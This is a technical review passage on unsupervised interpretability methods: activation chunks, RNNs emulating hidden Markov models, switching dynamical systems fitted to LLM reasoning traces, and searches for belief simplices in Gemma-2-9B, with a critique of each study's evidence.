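A network may also repeat whole sequences of activations, such as those it produces while reading a common word. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) calls these recurring patterns chunks, by analogy with the way people group familiar items in memory. It proposes three ways to find them, only two of which work without labels.

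For small recurrent networks, the researchers clustered the values of each neuron separately and wrote each hidden vector as a string of cluster numbers. They then repeatedly joined strings that often occurred next to each other, the way tokenizers build words from letters. On artificial sequences containing the word ABCD, this produced recurring chunks matching the word. Interventions supported the result. When they set the hidden vector to the state for A and then gave the network a B, it predicted C.

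This would not work with thousands of neurons, so for the language model LLaMA-3-8B the researchers averaged the activations at every occurrence of a known word, such as "cheese", and kept the neurons whose values varied least. Setting those neurons to their average values made the model write about cheese. But this method is supervised, because it needs to be given the word and its positions.

The unsupervised method for large models learns a dictionary of 2,000 vectors for each layer, so that every activation has a high cosine similarity to at least one of them. This is close to k-means with cosine distance. Wu and colleagues trained the dictionaries on sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma* and used part-of-speech tags only afterwards, to interpret the results. Some chunks closely matched a part of speech, and the match was usually best in early layers.

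This is weak evidence for hidden states. A word's part of speech often follows from the word itself, so a chunk could match it by recording the current token. Wu and colleagues also picked the best of 2,000 chunks for each part of speech, so some high correlations are likely by chance. The method doesn't yet provide the transitions that an automaton needs, because each dictionary entry describes a single position. Wu and colleagues leave unsupervised discovery of multi-token chunks to future work. A follow-up, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), leaves open how chunks develop during training.

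### When a cluster is not a state

In the automata so far, the input determines the state, but the states of an HMM change at random. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to generate sequences with the same statistics as those of an HMM. The networks received random noise at every step instead of symbols. The HMMs included chains of two to five states, in which the process can move only to a neighboring state. The trained networks did not work by having a separate stable point for each hidden state and letting noise occasionally push them from one to another, as might be expected.

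Without noise, a trained network settled at the same point from any starting vector. With noise, its hidden vector moved around a closed loop, slowly in some regions and quickly between them. Each slow region favored a different output symbol. While the vector was in a slow region, two groups of neurons gradually accumulated the noise, which eventually brought the vector to the region's edge. There, a few "kick neurons" were close to becoming active. A little more noise activated them, and they drove the vector along a nearly fixed path to the next slow region.

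Torre and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on a network trained on a two-state HMM. The network had six kick neurons, three for each direction. Silencing the relevant three trapped the vector in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Changing neurons outside the circuit did not stop the switching.

A clustering algorithm would probably find the slow regions, because the vector spends most of its time there, and the transition counts would look like those of a small Markov chain. But the number of clusters could differ from the number of hidden states. For chain-shaped HMMs, the networks had no more slow regions with five hidden states than with two. In the three-state chain, for example, the middle state emits the first and third symbols with equal probability. The networks produced such intermediate probabilities by adjusting how the vector's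 position on the loop maps to the output. K-means would return five clusters if k were set to five, but the boundaries between them would be largely arbitrary.

Another possible explanation for the missing regions is that the networks never learned the extra states. Torre and colleagues judged the match by comparing whole sequences, symbol frequencies, transitions between successive symbols and how often the output changed, and a process with fewer hidden states might also score well on these measures. The networks also generated sequences rather than predicting them as a language model does. A network that predicts an HMM's output has to represent its uncertainty about the hidden state, and may use a different mechanism to do so.

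The slow regions also differ from HMM states in how the network leaves them. In an HMM, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the process has been there. In these networks it depends on how much noise has accumulated, so a vector near the edge of a region is more likely to leave than one in the middle. A cluster label discards this information. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether the time already spent in a cluster, or the cluster before it, helps predict the next one. If either does, the clusters are not the states of a Markov chain, even if the transition counts look convincing. The test can be used on any network, including one trained on an HMM, as in Abdullah X's k-means benchmark.

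## Fitting switching dynamical systems to reasoning traces

A switching dynamical system combines a continuous vector with a hidden discrete regime that determines which equation updates the vector at each step. The vector keeps information that a cluster label discards, such as how close it is to the edge of its region. Researchers have begun to fit these systems to large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They hope to find regimes that correspond to phases of reasoning, such as calculating or checking, without labelling any sentences.

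The approach comes from neuroscience. *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns* (Maboudi, Ackermann et al., 2018) fitted 30-state HMMs to short bursts of hippocampal activity in rats that were not running, without using any information about the rats' positions. The researchers then decoded activity from periods of running and found that the states corresponded to places on the track. In one session the median position error was 5 cm, compared with 47 cm after they shuffled the link between states and positions. Reasoning traces rarely offer such a clear outside measurement to check the states against.

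### From sentences to regimes

Let z(t) be a vector that summarises the network's activation at sentence t. The regime s changes from one sentence to the next according to a transition matrix, as in an HMM, and the vector follows

```
z(t+1) = A_s z(t) + b_s + noise
```

Each regime has its own matrix A_s, constant b_s and amount of noise. With a single regime, the model is an ordinary linear model that predicts each vector from the previous one. A regime describes how activations move. It is not a belief state, because nothing in the model refers to the process that generated the training text.

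Researchers usually record one activation per sentence, at its last token, where attention can already have gathered information from the whole sentence. These vectors have thousands of dimensions, too many for a separate matrix per regime, so the next step is to shorten them, with either principal component analysis (PCA) or a contrastive encoder. A contrastive encoder is a neural network that learns to give similar outputs for related inputs and different outputs for unrelated ones. For reasoning traces, adjacent sentences count as related. Sentences far apart in a trace, or from different problems, count as unrelated. Training minimizes

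```
−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ]
```

where z⁺ is the output for a related sentence, each z⁻ is the output for an unrelated one, and τ controls how strongly the closest outputs dominate. The encoder needs no labels, but it does reward trajectories that change smoothly.

Expectation-maximisation then fits the regimes, much as Baum–Welch fits an HMM. Suppose z is a single number and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Regime 1 moves z to 0.9z, and regime 2 moves it to 0.5z + 1. If z goes from 1 to 1.4, regime 1's prediction is off by 0.5 and regime 2's by only 0.1, so the step is about 20 times more probable under regime 2. If the probability of regime 1 was 0.9 before this step, the probability of regime 2 is now about 0.69. The algorithm makes such estimates for every sentence, working forwards and backwards through the trace. It then refits each regime's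 equation by least squares, weighting each step by the regime's probability at that step.

The researcher still has to choose the number of regimes. The usual method is to fit several models and keep the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

```
BIC = −2 log(likelihood) + (number of parameters) × log(number of observations)
```

The second term penalizes complexity. With 40-dimensional vectors, each extra regime adds 1,600 parameters for A, 40 for b and 820 for the noise, so it has to improve the fit a lot to offset the penalty.

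BIC works well if one of the candidate models is roughly correct. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated data from two-state models with structure that a standard HMM ignores, such as outliers or a drift over time. BIC tended to choose too many states, because the extra states absorbed that structure. Sentence activations almost certainly don't follow a few linear equations with Gaussian noise, so BIC may choose however many linear pieces are useful for describing them, whether or not the network has that many regimes.

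### Four regimes in short traces

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded final-layer activations from eight language models, ranging from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, on standard question-answering benchmarks. They collected about 9,800 traces, with 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps in total. A single linear model predicted the next activation with an R² of about 0.51. Its errors fell into several clusters, which suggested that the steps followed more than one rule, and information criteria favored four regimes.

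They fitted a four-regime model to the first 40 principal components, which hold about half of the variance. Its R² on held-out traces was about 0.68. A separate table gives 0.74 for the full model and 0.58 for a one-regime model on the same 40 components, so the regimes add about 0.16 in that table.

These regimes may not be phases of reasoning. The traces average only about four steps, so a regime has little time to begin, last and end. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes might be decomposing a problem, synthesising an answer, exploring and getting stuck, but they don't test these interpretations against labelled sentences. They also don't report whether the clusters correspond to particular models or benchmarks. If they do, the clusters would appear even if no trace switched between regimes.

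The size of the gain is also uncertain. A fair forecast must estimate the current regime using only the sentences so far. Carson and Reisizadeh define their estimate this way, but they describe computing it with both the forward and backward passes of the fitting algorithm, and the backward pass also uses later sentences, including the one to be predicted.

A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, had an R² of 0.73 on those problems and 0.65 on a different benchmark. Its R² fell to 0.48 on Mistral-7B's solutions to the same math problems. Principal components from different networks don't naturally correspond to each other, so the lower R² is weak evidence about whether the two networks have similar regimes.

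Their second experiment is more informative because it has longer traces and an outside measurement. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted prompts promoting misinformation into traces of about 50 sentences, and at each step asked the language model whether the false claim was true. Its answers mostly stayed near "false" or moved sharply to "true". A three-regime model predicted Llama-2-70B's next activation with an R² of 0.72 and its final answer about the claim with 88 per cent accuracy. A recurrent network, which can learn nonlinear rules without discrete regimes, scored 0.48 (0.57 to 0.58 in the paper's text) and 68 per cent. This supports switching between stances when prompts promote a false claim, but it is weaker evidence for regimes in ordinary reasoning.

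### Reasoning models and their base models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan et al., 2026) compares four base models with versions that were further trained in reasoning. Three of the reasoning models were based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The benchmarks were GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP (both math word problems), MATH-500 (harder math) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). The researchers used CEBRA, a contrastive encoder developed for neuroscience, and chose the number of regimes by BIC.

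They report four measures. The effective number of regimes counts regimes, giving less weight to rare ones. Persistence is the share of steps on which the regime stays the same. Transition structure is the average distance between a row of the transition matrix and a uniform distribution over regimes. The spectral gap is small when the starting regime affects the probabilities of later regimes for many steps. The fifth column below is calculated from the first two measures, as explained after the table.

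| Pair (base → reasoning) | Effective regimes | Persistence | Transition structure | Persistence − 1/effective regimes | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
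| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence increases clearly only in Llama-8B and, to a lesser extent, in the 32B pair. It hardly changes in Qwen-1.5B and falls slightly in Qwen-14B. Transition structure increases in every pair, which Harrasse and colleagues treat as their most consistent result.

But transition structure is almost entirely determined by the other two measures. If there are K regimes, and the probability of staying put is the only entry above 1/K in a row of the transition matrix, then the row's distance from uniform is that probability minus 1/K. The fifth column applies this formula to the table's averages, and matches the reported transition structure to within 0.02 in all eight cases. Transition structure therefore rises if regimes last longer or if there are more of them. In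 Qwen-14B it rises because the effective number of regimes nearly doubles. So higher transition structure is little evidence that the reasoning models move between regimes in a more organised way.

Persistence is also hard to compare between models with different numbers of regimes. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting a regime into identical copies can lower persistence without changing the fit. For example, a model might have three equally common regimes that each persist with probability 0.8. If one is split into two copies, and the process picks a copy at random whenever it stays in that regime, persistence falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

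This may explain the exception. When Harrasse and colleagues gave every model five regimes, persistence was higher in the reasoning model in all 12 combinations of the three smaller pairs and four benchmarks. For Qwen-14B, the average rose from about 0.66 to 0.81. However, this comparison isn't neutral either, because BIC had chosen only about three regimes for the base version of Qwen-14B, and forcing it to have five could have split its real regimes and artificially lowered its persistence.

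Trace length is another possible explanation. Reasoning models usually write more sentences per problem. With more data, BIC can select more regimes even if the dynamics are the same, because the improvement in fit grows faster than the penalty as observations are added. Persistence would also rise if each phase took more sentences. Harrasse and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K problems that both models in a pair solved correctly, and persistence still rose in both Qwen pairs they tested, from 0.71 to 0.90 in Qwen-14B. That rules out correctness as the whole explanation, but doesn't control for trace length.

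Harrasse and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and refitted the regimes at several points. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. Persistence fell over the run. They suggest that persistence may need longer training or updates to all of the weights to recover fully. But this is the only experiment in which they controlled the training, and its result went against the claim in the paper's title.

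### Smoothness from the encoder

An encoder that learns to place adjacent sentences close together could create persistent regimes by itself. To test this, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoder with related pairs drawn at random from non-adjacent sentences in the same trace. They then fitted five regimes to the sentences in their true order.

For Qwen-14B on GSM8K, persistence fell from 0.74 to 0.50 in the base model and from 0.82 to 0.76 in the reasoning model. The reasoning model still had higher persistence in all 12 settings, though by only 0.01 for Qwen-14B on MATH-500. So the reward for smoothness inflates persistence in some models, but it doesn't explain why reasoning models have more of it.

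The new encoder still learns to group sentences from the same trace. A regime that mainly reflected the topic of the problem would persist throughout a trace even if the model's way of reasoning kept changing. PCA doesn't have this bias. According to Harrasse and colleagues, PCA shows the same kind of difference between base and reasoning models, but with much lower persistence and more fragmented regimes. They prefer CEBRA partly because it balances predictive fit and structure better. Predictive fit isn't a fair way to compare the encoders, since each model predicts its own encoder's output and smooth outputs are easier to predict.

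As another control, Harrasse and colleagues varied a prior that they describe as encouraging persistence, and the results barely changed. But their formula adds the same amount to every entry of the transition matrix, which pulls the rows slightly towards uniform, if anything. Removing the prior therefore doesn't test for a bias towards persistence.

### Shuffled sentences and Markov tests

Refitting a model to shuffled data is a common control in neuroscience, as *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* explains. Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the encoder's vectors within each trace before fitting. On GSM8K, shuffling shortened the average unbroken stretch of one regime from 7.98 sentences to 3.04 for the Qwen-14B reasoning model, and from 3.20 to 1.96 for the base model. The difference between base and reasoning models was larger with the true order in all 12 settings.

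The regimes therefore depend partly on the order of the sentences. If five regimes were equally common and appeared in random order, the average stretch would be 1.25 sentences. The longer stretches after shuffling suggest that some regimes are much more common than others, or that some traces stay mostly in one regime.

Shuffling also removed the advantage of switching. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the switching model's R² was 0.035 to 0.116 higher than a single linear model's when sentences were in their true order, but lower in every case after shuffling. With the true order, the gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six comparisons. If reasoning training gave networks clearer regimes, we would expect the opposite. This doesn't rule out a reorganisation, but it means that more persistent regimes were not more useful for prediction.

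The order of sentences may also matter less for reaching the answer than for describing the activations. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of written reasoning and gave them to models as text, and the models could still extract the answers almost as well. This doesn't directly contradict the idea that a regime sequence depends on order, since the models computed new activations for the shuffled text and didn't have to produce the reasoning themselves.

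A switching model assumes that the next regime depends only on the current one, so squaring the one-step transition matrix should give the two-step transition probabilities. Harrasse and colleagues measured how far the recovered regimes departed from this rule and found smaller departures in reasoning models than in randomly reordered sequences. This is a weak test, because a sequence with no memory also obeys the rule, apart from sampling noise.

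They also compared first-order models with second-order ones, in which the next regime depends on the previous two. First-order models had the better BIC in most runs on reasoning models. With five regimes, a second-order model has 100 free transition probabilities instead of 20, so the simpler model may score better because there is too little data to detect longer memory. One way to check this is to run the comparison on simulated sequences with known second-order memory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to records of AI agents' actions, does this for a similar test and finds that the test usually detects the memory.

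Another problem with the test on reasoning traces is that the fitting algorithm assumes first-order switching when it assigns regimes to sentences, which may make the resulting sequence look more first-order than it is. Simulations that include the whole fitting procedure would show how large this effect is.

### Swapping and transplanting the dynamics

Harrasse and colleagues next kept the fitted equations but randomly swapped which regime each one belonged to. Predictions became much worse, especially in later layers. They conclude that the regimes are distinct ways of moving, not arbitrary clusters.

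However, a system with no regimes can pass this test. For example, the single rule x′ = 1 − 2x² keeps x between −1 and 1. Over a long run, the best straight line for predicting x′ from x has an R² of 0. Two lines, one for negative x and one for positive x, reach about 0.95 because each approximates half of the curve. Swapping the two lines ruins the predictions, even though the same equation applies at every step. Also, the swap changes only the fitted model, so it can't show that the language model uses the regimes.

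Transplanting the dynamics from a reasoning model into the corresponding base model changes how the base model behaves. Every 20 tokens, a program finds the reasoning model's regime closest to the base model's current activation and looks up the regime most likely to come next. It then adds a vector to the residual stream that pushes the activation towards where the next regime's equation would take it. Harrasse and colleagues tried this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With eight new attempts per problem, the modified Qwen-1.5B solved 60 per cent of 50 GSM8K problems, and Llama-8B solved 46 per cent of 30. In four other settings, the modified models solved between 22 and 33 per cent.

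The baseline of zero makes these numbers look better than they are. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43 per cent of the time. If it then gets eight more attempts with no intervention, it has a 57 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once. Harrasse and colleagues chose the problems because the model's first eight attempts failed, and they don't report a second set of attempts by the unmodified model. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the transplant.

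The intervention may also have little to do with moving between regimes. When a regime persists more than half the time, the most likely next regime is the same one, so at typical persistence levels the program would mostly push the base model to stay where it is. The formula gives the added vector a fixed length of 8 whenever the activation is longer than 10, however small the predicted change. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

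### Where labels come back in

Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to choose among partly written answers, in a method called PrefixGuard. A reasoning model starts four answers and stops each at a quarter of its token budget. A fixed formula scores these beginnings, partly by how much time each has spent in regimes associated with wrong answers. PrefixGuard then finishes the best-scoring one, generates some new attempts and selects a final answer. It beat self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points.

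Gains in 11 of 12 settings would be unlikely if the method made no difference. The individual gains are less certain, because the sets contain only 18 to 50 problems. The largest gain, 12.5 points for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, comes from 21 problems, and the standard deviation for self-consistency there was 21.7 points. The gain was larger than the standard deviations of both methods in only three settings.

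PrefixGuard is also supervised, because it uses the correctness of earlier answers to identify which regimes are bad. A classifier trained on the same activations and correctness labels might do just as well without any regimes, and comparing the two would show what the switching model adds.

The names of the regimes come from labels. The researchers wrote a list of reasoning stages, and another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assigned one to each sentence. In Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences about managing uncertainty and 68 per cent of those in which the model checked its work. In Qwen-14B, these two stages fell mainly into separate regimes. Sentences about planning and setting up the problem were spread more widely across regimes. The match between regimes and stages is informative because the labels weren't used in the fit, but the fit alone doesn't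 show that a regime represents "checking".

A researcher who is willing to use such labels may not need activations. *PRISM* (2026) has a language model sort each reasoning step into one of four categories, then counts how often each category follows the one or several before it. An activation-based regime would justify the extra work only if it predicted something that these text categories don't.

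Unsupervised methods can also allow a model to be in more than one regime at a time. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on one activation per sentence. It finds directions associated with behaviors such as reflection and backtracking, and strengthens or suppresses those behaviors by changing the activations along these directions. Several directions can be active in the same sentence, so this approach can represent a model that is calculating and expressing doubt at once, but it doesn't predict which directions will be active in the next sentence.

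### Regimes or convenient cuts

A network could produce most of the measurements above just by tracking its progress through the problem. If the activation in a 25-sentence trace moves steadily along a curve from problem to answer, and the curve is divided into five equal regimes, persistence is 0.83 and transition structure is 0.64. Both are within the ranges that Harrasse and colleagues report for reasoning models with five regimes (0.73 to 0.85 for persistence and 0.55 to 0.65 for transition structure). Shuffling the sentences destroys the long stretches within a regime, and straight-line equations fitted to different parts of the curve are not interchangeable. The first regime would also tend to match "setting up" and the last "giving the answer".

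*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found a pattern like this when it clustered reasoning steps and counted the transitions between clusters. Some clusters mostly began traces and others mostly ended them, and their order closely followed the positions of the steps. The paper takes this as evidence of meaningful phases, but activations that only encoded position would give the same result. Position is a weaker explanation for the checking and uncertainty regimes in Harrasse and colleagues' study, since a model can check its work at many points. Comparing sentences from the same part of a trace would help separate the effects of phase and position.

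Another check is to fit a single linear model to the real traces, simulate new traces from it, and run the entire procedure on those. The simulated traces contain no regimes, so any persistence or extra regimes in the results must come from the method. Brain researchers use this check on recordings of changing connections between regions. *LSD alters dynamic integration and segregation in the human brain* compares the time spent in each brain state with simulations from such a model. *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships* describes a reanalysis in which a single stationary linear process could account for the data from most subjects. Even rejecting the linear model wouldn't prove that regimes exist, because a single nonlinear rule could also be responsible. The switching model should therefore beat a nonlinear model without regimes on new traces, as Carson and Reisizadeh's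 did in the misinformation experiment, using only past sentences to estimate the regime.

To test whether the order of the regimes matters, researchers could borrow a control from Maboudi and colleagues, who shuffled the entries of the transition matrix but left the probabilities of staying in the same state unchanged. If real traces fit the original matrix no better than the shuffled ones, the model captures stretches of similar activations but no rule for moving between them. The sentence shuffle can't separate these two kinds of structure because it destroys both the stretches and their order.

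Intervening on the activations could provide more direct evidence. If a regime appears to correspond to checking, moving an activation into it should make the model check its work where it otherwise wouldn't, more often than an equally large shift in a random direction would. The effect should last about as long as the fitted transition matrix predicts. There would be no reason to expect that duration if the regime were just a convenient segment of a smooth trajectory.

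## Looking for belief simplices in a large language model

If a large language model represents beliefs the way small transformers do, some of its activations should form simplices whose corners correspond to hidden states of the text. Nobody has a list of those states, so a supervised probe can't find them. In April 2026, Levinson published a method that looks for the shapes themselves and applied it to Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with about 9 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

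1. Group the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into low-dimensional subspaces.
2. Fit a simplex to the activations in each subspace.
3. Choose the number of corners, or vertices.
4. Test whether an activation's position in the simplex helps predict the model's output.

### Grouping features into subspaces

Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Levinson used a public SAE for layer 20 of Gemma. It has about 16,000 features, of which about 68 are active on an average token. If a triangle of beliefs lies in a plane of the activation space, the features that reconstruct it should have decoder directions close to that plane.

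*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) introduced the idea of clustering decoder directions to find shapes with more than one dimension. Some of the clusters in GPT-2 contained circles, with the days of the week, the months or the years in order around them. The researchers could spot these circles in plots because they knew what a circle of weekdays should look like.

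Levinson used k-subspace clustering, which works like k-means except that each cluster has a subspace instead of a central point. The algorithm assigns each decoder direction d_i to the nearest subspace, refits each subspace to its members and repeats. This reduces

```
Σ_i  min over c of ‖ d_i − P_c d_i ‖²
```

where P_c d_i is the closest point to d_i in subspace c. The method suits simplices better than grouping similar directions does. If an equilateral triangle is centered on the origin, the directions to its corners are 120 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity is −0.5. A method that looks for high similarity would separate them, but k-subspace clustering can put them together because they lie in the same plane.

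Some evidence suggests that decoder directions crowd into small subspaces. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered the decoder directions of published SAEs and counted how many principal components explained 80 per cent of the variance in each cluster. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many features as components in GPT-2, and 1.67 times as many in Mistral-7B. But the clustering methods were similarity-based, so the clusters were bound to be fairly compact.

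In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took nine features of Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colors, days and temperatures, and tried to recover the three groups. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, but measures based on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked much better. This is a reason to doubt clustering by decoder direction. The test was small, and k-subspace clustering can find groups that cosine similarity misses. But it still uses only the directions, and a feature that helps to represent two concepts may point partly outside both subspaces.

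A small cluster can also look low-dimensional just because it has few features. Any four vectors lie in a four-dimensional subspace, and one of Levinson's candidates has only four features.

### Fitting the vertices

For the second step, Levinson used AANet, a neural network that van Dijk, Tong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks*. They designed it mainly for biology, where cells often vary continuously between a few extreme types. *AAnet Resolves a Continuum of Spatially Localized Cell States* later applied it to breast cancer.

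AANet is an autoencoder, so it compresses each data point to a few numbers and then reconstructs the point from them. With K vertices, the encoder computes K − 1 numbers, and the last coordinate is whatever brings the total to 1:

```
z = (e₁, e₂, …, e_{K−1}, 1 − e₁ − e₂ − … − e_{K−1})
```

Training reduces the reconstruction error, with penalties for negative coordinates and for a sum of e's above 1. The resulting barycentric coordinates give a point's position as a weighted average of the vertices. For example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives the first vertex a weight of 60%, the second 30% and the third 10%. Decoding (1, 0, 0) gives the activation that corresponds to the first vertex.

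The researcher chooses the number of vertices by finding the elbow in the loss, the point after which adding vertices reduces the error only slightly. When van Dijk and colleagues generated data with two to five vertices, the elbow appeared at the correct number each time.

AANet learns how to bend the data to fit a simplex, whereas older methods either left the data as it was or bent it in a fixed way. When Van Dijk and colleagues projected a triangle onto smaller and smaller spheres, only AANet consistently recovered the corners. This flexibility is a disadvantage when the question is whether a simplex is there at all. AANet can learn simplex coordinates even when a simplex fits the original data poorly, which Van Dijk and colleagues list as an advantage, so a good fit is weak evidence for a simplex. The small transformers represented beliefs linearly, so an ordinary linear fit would be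 a stricter test for the same structure in Gemma.

The vertices also depend partly on the chosen noise level. Van Dijk and colleagues add noise to the coordinates during training to control how closely the vertices fit the data, and with too little noise the vertices can lie well outside it. Several simplices can enclose the same data, as with the triangles around the Mess3 fractal, so the corners of the one selected by a noise setting aren't necessarily the true hidden states.

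### Five known sources

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five independent sources, three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, like those Shai and colleagues used. Together the sources had a vocabulary of 432 tokens. Levinson deliberately made the task hard because beliefs in a real language model would probably be noisy and mixed with other information. The network's most likely next token was correct 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing.

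The best setting produced six clusters. Five each best predicted the beliefs of a different source, and Levinson treated the sixth as noise. On held-out data, R² was 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the three Mess3 sources and 0.58 and 0.55 for the two Bloch Walks, with a mean of 0.61. For the clusters linked to Mess3, the elbow was always at three vertices, the correct number.

The clustering and the simplex fits used no labels, but Levinson used the known beliefs to match clusters to sources and to choose the best setting. There were 13 levels of SAE sparsity and three layers, giving 39 combinations before varying the number of clusters. Nobody can rank settings this way in Gemma. Each cluster's score is its best match among five sources, so it would also help to know what R² a random division of the features into six groups can reach.

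The Bloch Walks show a further limitation. Their states fill a disc, which has no corners, but AANet must place at least two vertices around it. The regression shows that the cluster contains information about the right source, but it doesn't test whether the simplex is the right shape. If Gemma represented something as a disc, the method could report a triangle with three states that don't exist.

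Plots of the network's principal components often separated the outputs of two or three sources in the same plane, which Levinson calls entanglement. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the nearly perpendicular subspaces that Shai and colleagues found, because principal component analysis can arbitrarily mix directions that have similar variance.

### Tiles and mixtures

Levinson selected 13 "priority" clusters in Gemma, each with three or more vertices, by their geometry alone, before testing whether they were related to the model's predictions. Three "null" clusters served as controls. Cluster names such as 512_181 apparently combine the number of clusters in a run with the cluster's own number.

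A cluster of features can form a convincing triangle even if it doesn't represent beliefs. Suppose one feature in the cluster is active in computer code, one in recipes and one in legal text, and no two are ever active together. AANet can place a vertex at each and reconstruct the data well, even if no activation lies between the vertices. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, because separate features cover separate regions and the mixture coordinates carry no information beyond that of the individual features.

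But tiling alone isn't evidence against a belief geometry, because SAEs often divide a real continuous shape among many features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that one feature in Llama-3.1-8B is active at the cold end of a curve of temperatures and another at the hot end. In Levinson's toy network, where a belief geometry was known to exist, one feature of the best cluster was active near one corner of each Mess3 triangle, and another near the other two corners. Whether tiled features reflect a belief geometry depends on whether intermediate positions are meaningful.

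To test this, Levinson predicted the probability that Gemma gives to each of 50 tokens, once from the barycentric coordinates and once from the single most predictive feature in the cluster. A cluster passed if the coordinates had a significantly higher R² across the 50 tokens. Levinson ran the test separately on contexts near the vertices and in the interior of the simplex.

Five of the 13 priority clusters passed at least one version. The table shows these five and the three null clusters. The KL ratio compares how much Gemma's forecasts differ between contexts near different vertices with how much they differ between contexts near the same vertex. A value of 1 means that the forecasts don't depend on which vertex a context is near.

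| Cluster | Features | Tokens better predicted by coordinates, near vertices | Passes in the interior | KL ratio | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | yes | 1.037 | – |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | yes | 1.166 | – |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | yes | 1.017 | – |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | yes | 1.164 | – |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | no | 1.037 | 0.419 |
| 512_138 (null) | 51 | 0% | no | 1.329 | 0.358 |
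| 512_345 (null) | 47 | 2% | no | 1.311 | 0.150 |
| 768_310 (null) | 17 | 16% | no | 1.108 | 0.272 |

Cluster 512_181 has the most consistent result. Near the vertices, its coordinates had a mean R² of 0.612, compared with 0.539 for the best single feature, and they beat that feature on every token in both versions of the test. For 768_596, the coordinates had a mean R² of 0.269 near the vertices, compared with 0.217 for the best single feature. In the interior, its coordinates predicted nothing, with an R² of −0.003, while the best single feature reached 0.093.

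### Several coordinates against one feature

Levinson concludes that the five clusters encode mixtures and that the test rules out tiling for them, but pure tiling can also pass the test. In the earlier example with features for code, recipes and legal text, suppose the three kinds of text are equally common and no context is a mixture. If a token has a probability of 0.1 in code, 0.2 in recipes and 0.3 in legal text, the coordinates predict it perfectly, for an R² of 1. The best single feature has an R² of only 0.75, because it can separate only one kind of text from the other two.

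The comparison is unfair because two or more numbers can carry more information than one. Overfitting is probably not the problem, since an ordinary regression can't have a negative R² on the data used to fit it, and the value of −0.003 therefore suggests that Levinson scored the predictions on held-out data. A better baseline would replace each context's coordinates with the label of its nearest vertex, which gives the regression as many numbers to fit. If the exact coordinates still did better, the position between vertices would matter. A regression on all the cluster's features would show whether the simplex adds anything to the SAE.

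If positions in the simplex represent beliefs, token probabilities should also change linearly between vertices. If a token has a probability of 0.1 at one vertex and 0.3 at another, a context halfway between them should give it a probability of 0.2, on average over everything else in the context. A researcher could test this by fitting the regression near the vertices and checking whether it predicts the probabilities in the interior without being refitted. There is no reason to expect this result from a set of unrelated tiles.

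Cluster 768_596 looks a lot like tiling. Near each of its three vertices, a different feature accounts for almost all of the cluster's activity (99, 97 and 100 per cent). The failure in the interior is also consistent with tiling. In 512_229, the same feature accounts for all the activity at two of the three vertices, so those vertices probably differ mainly in how strongly that feature is active.

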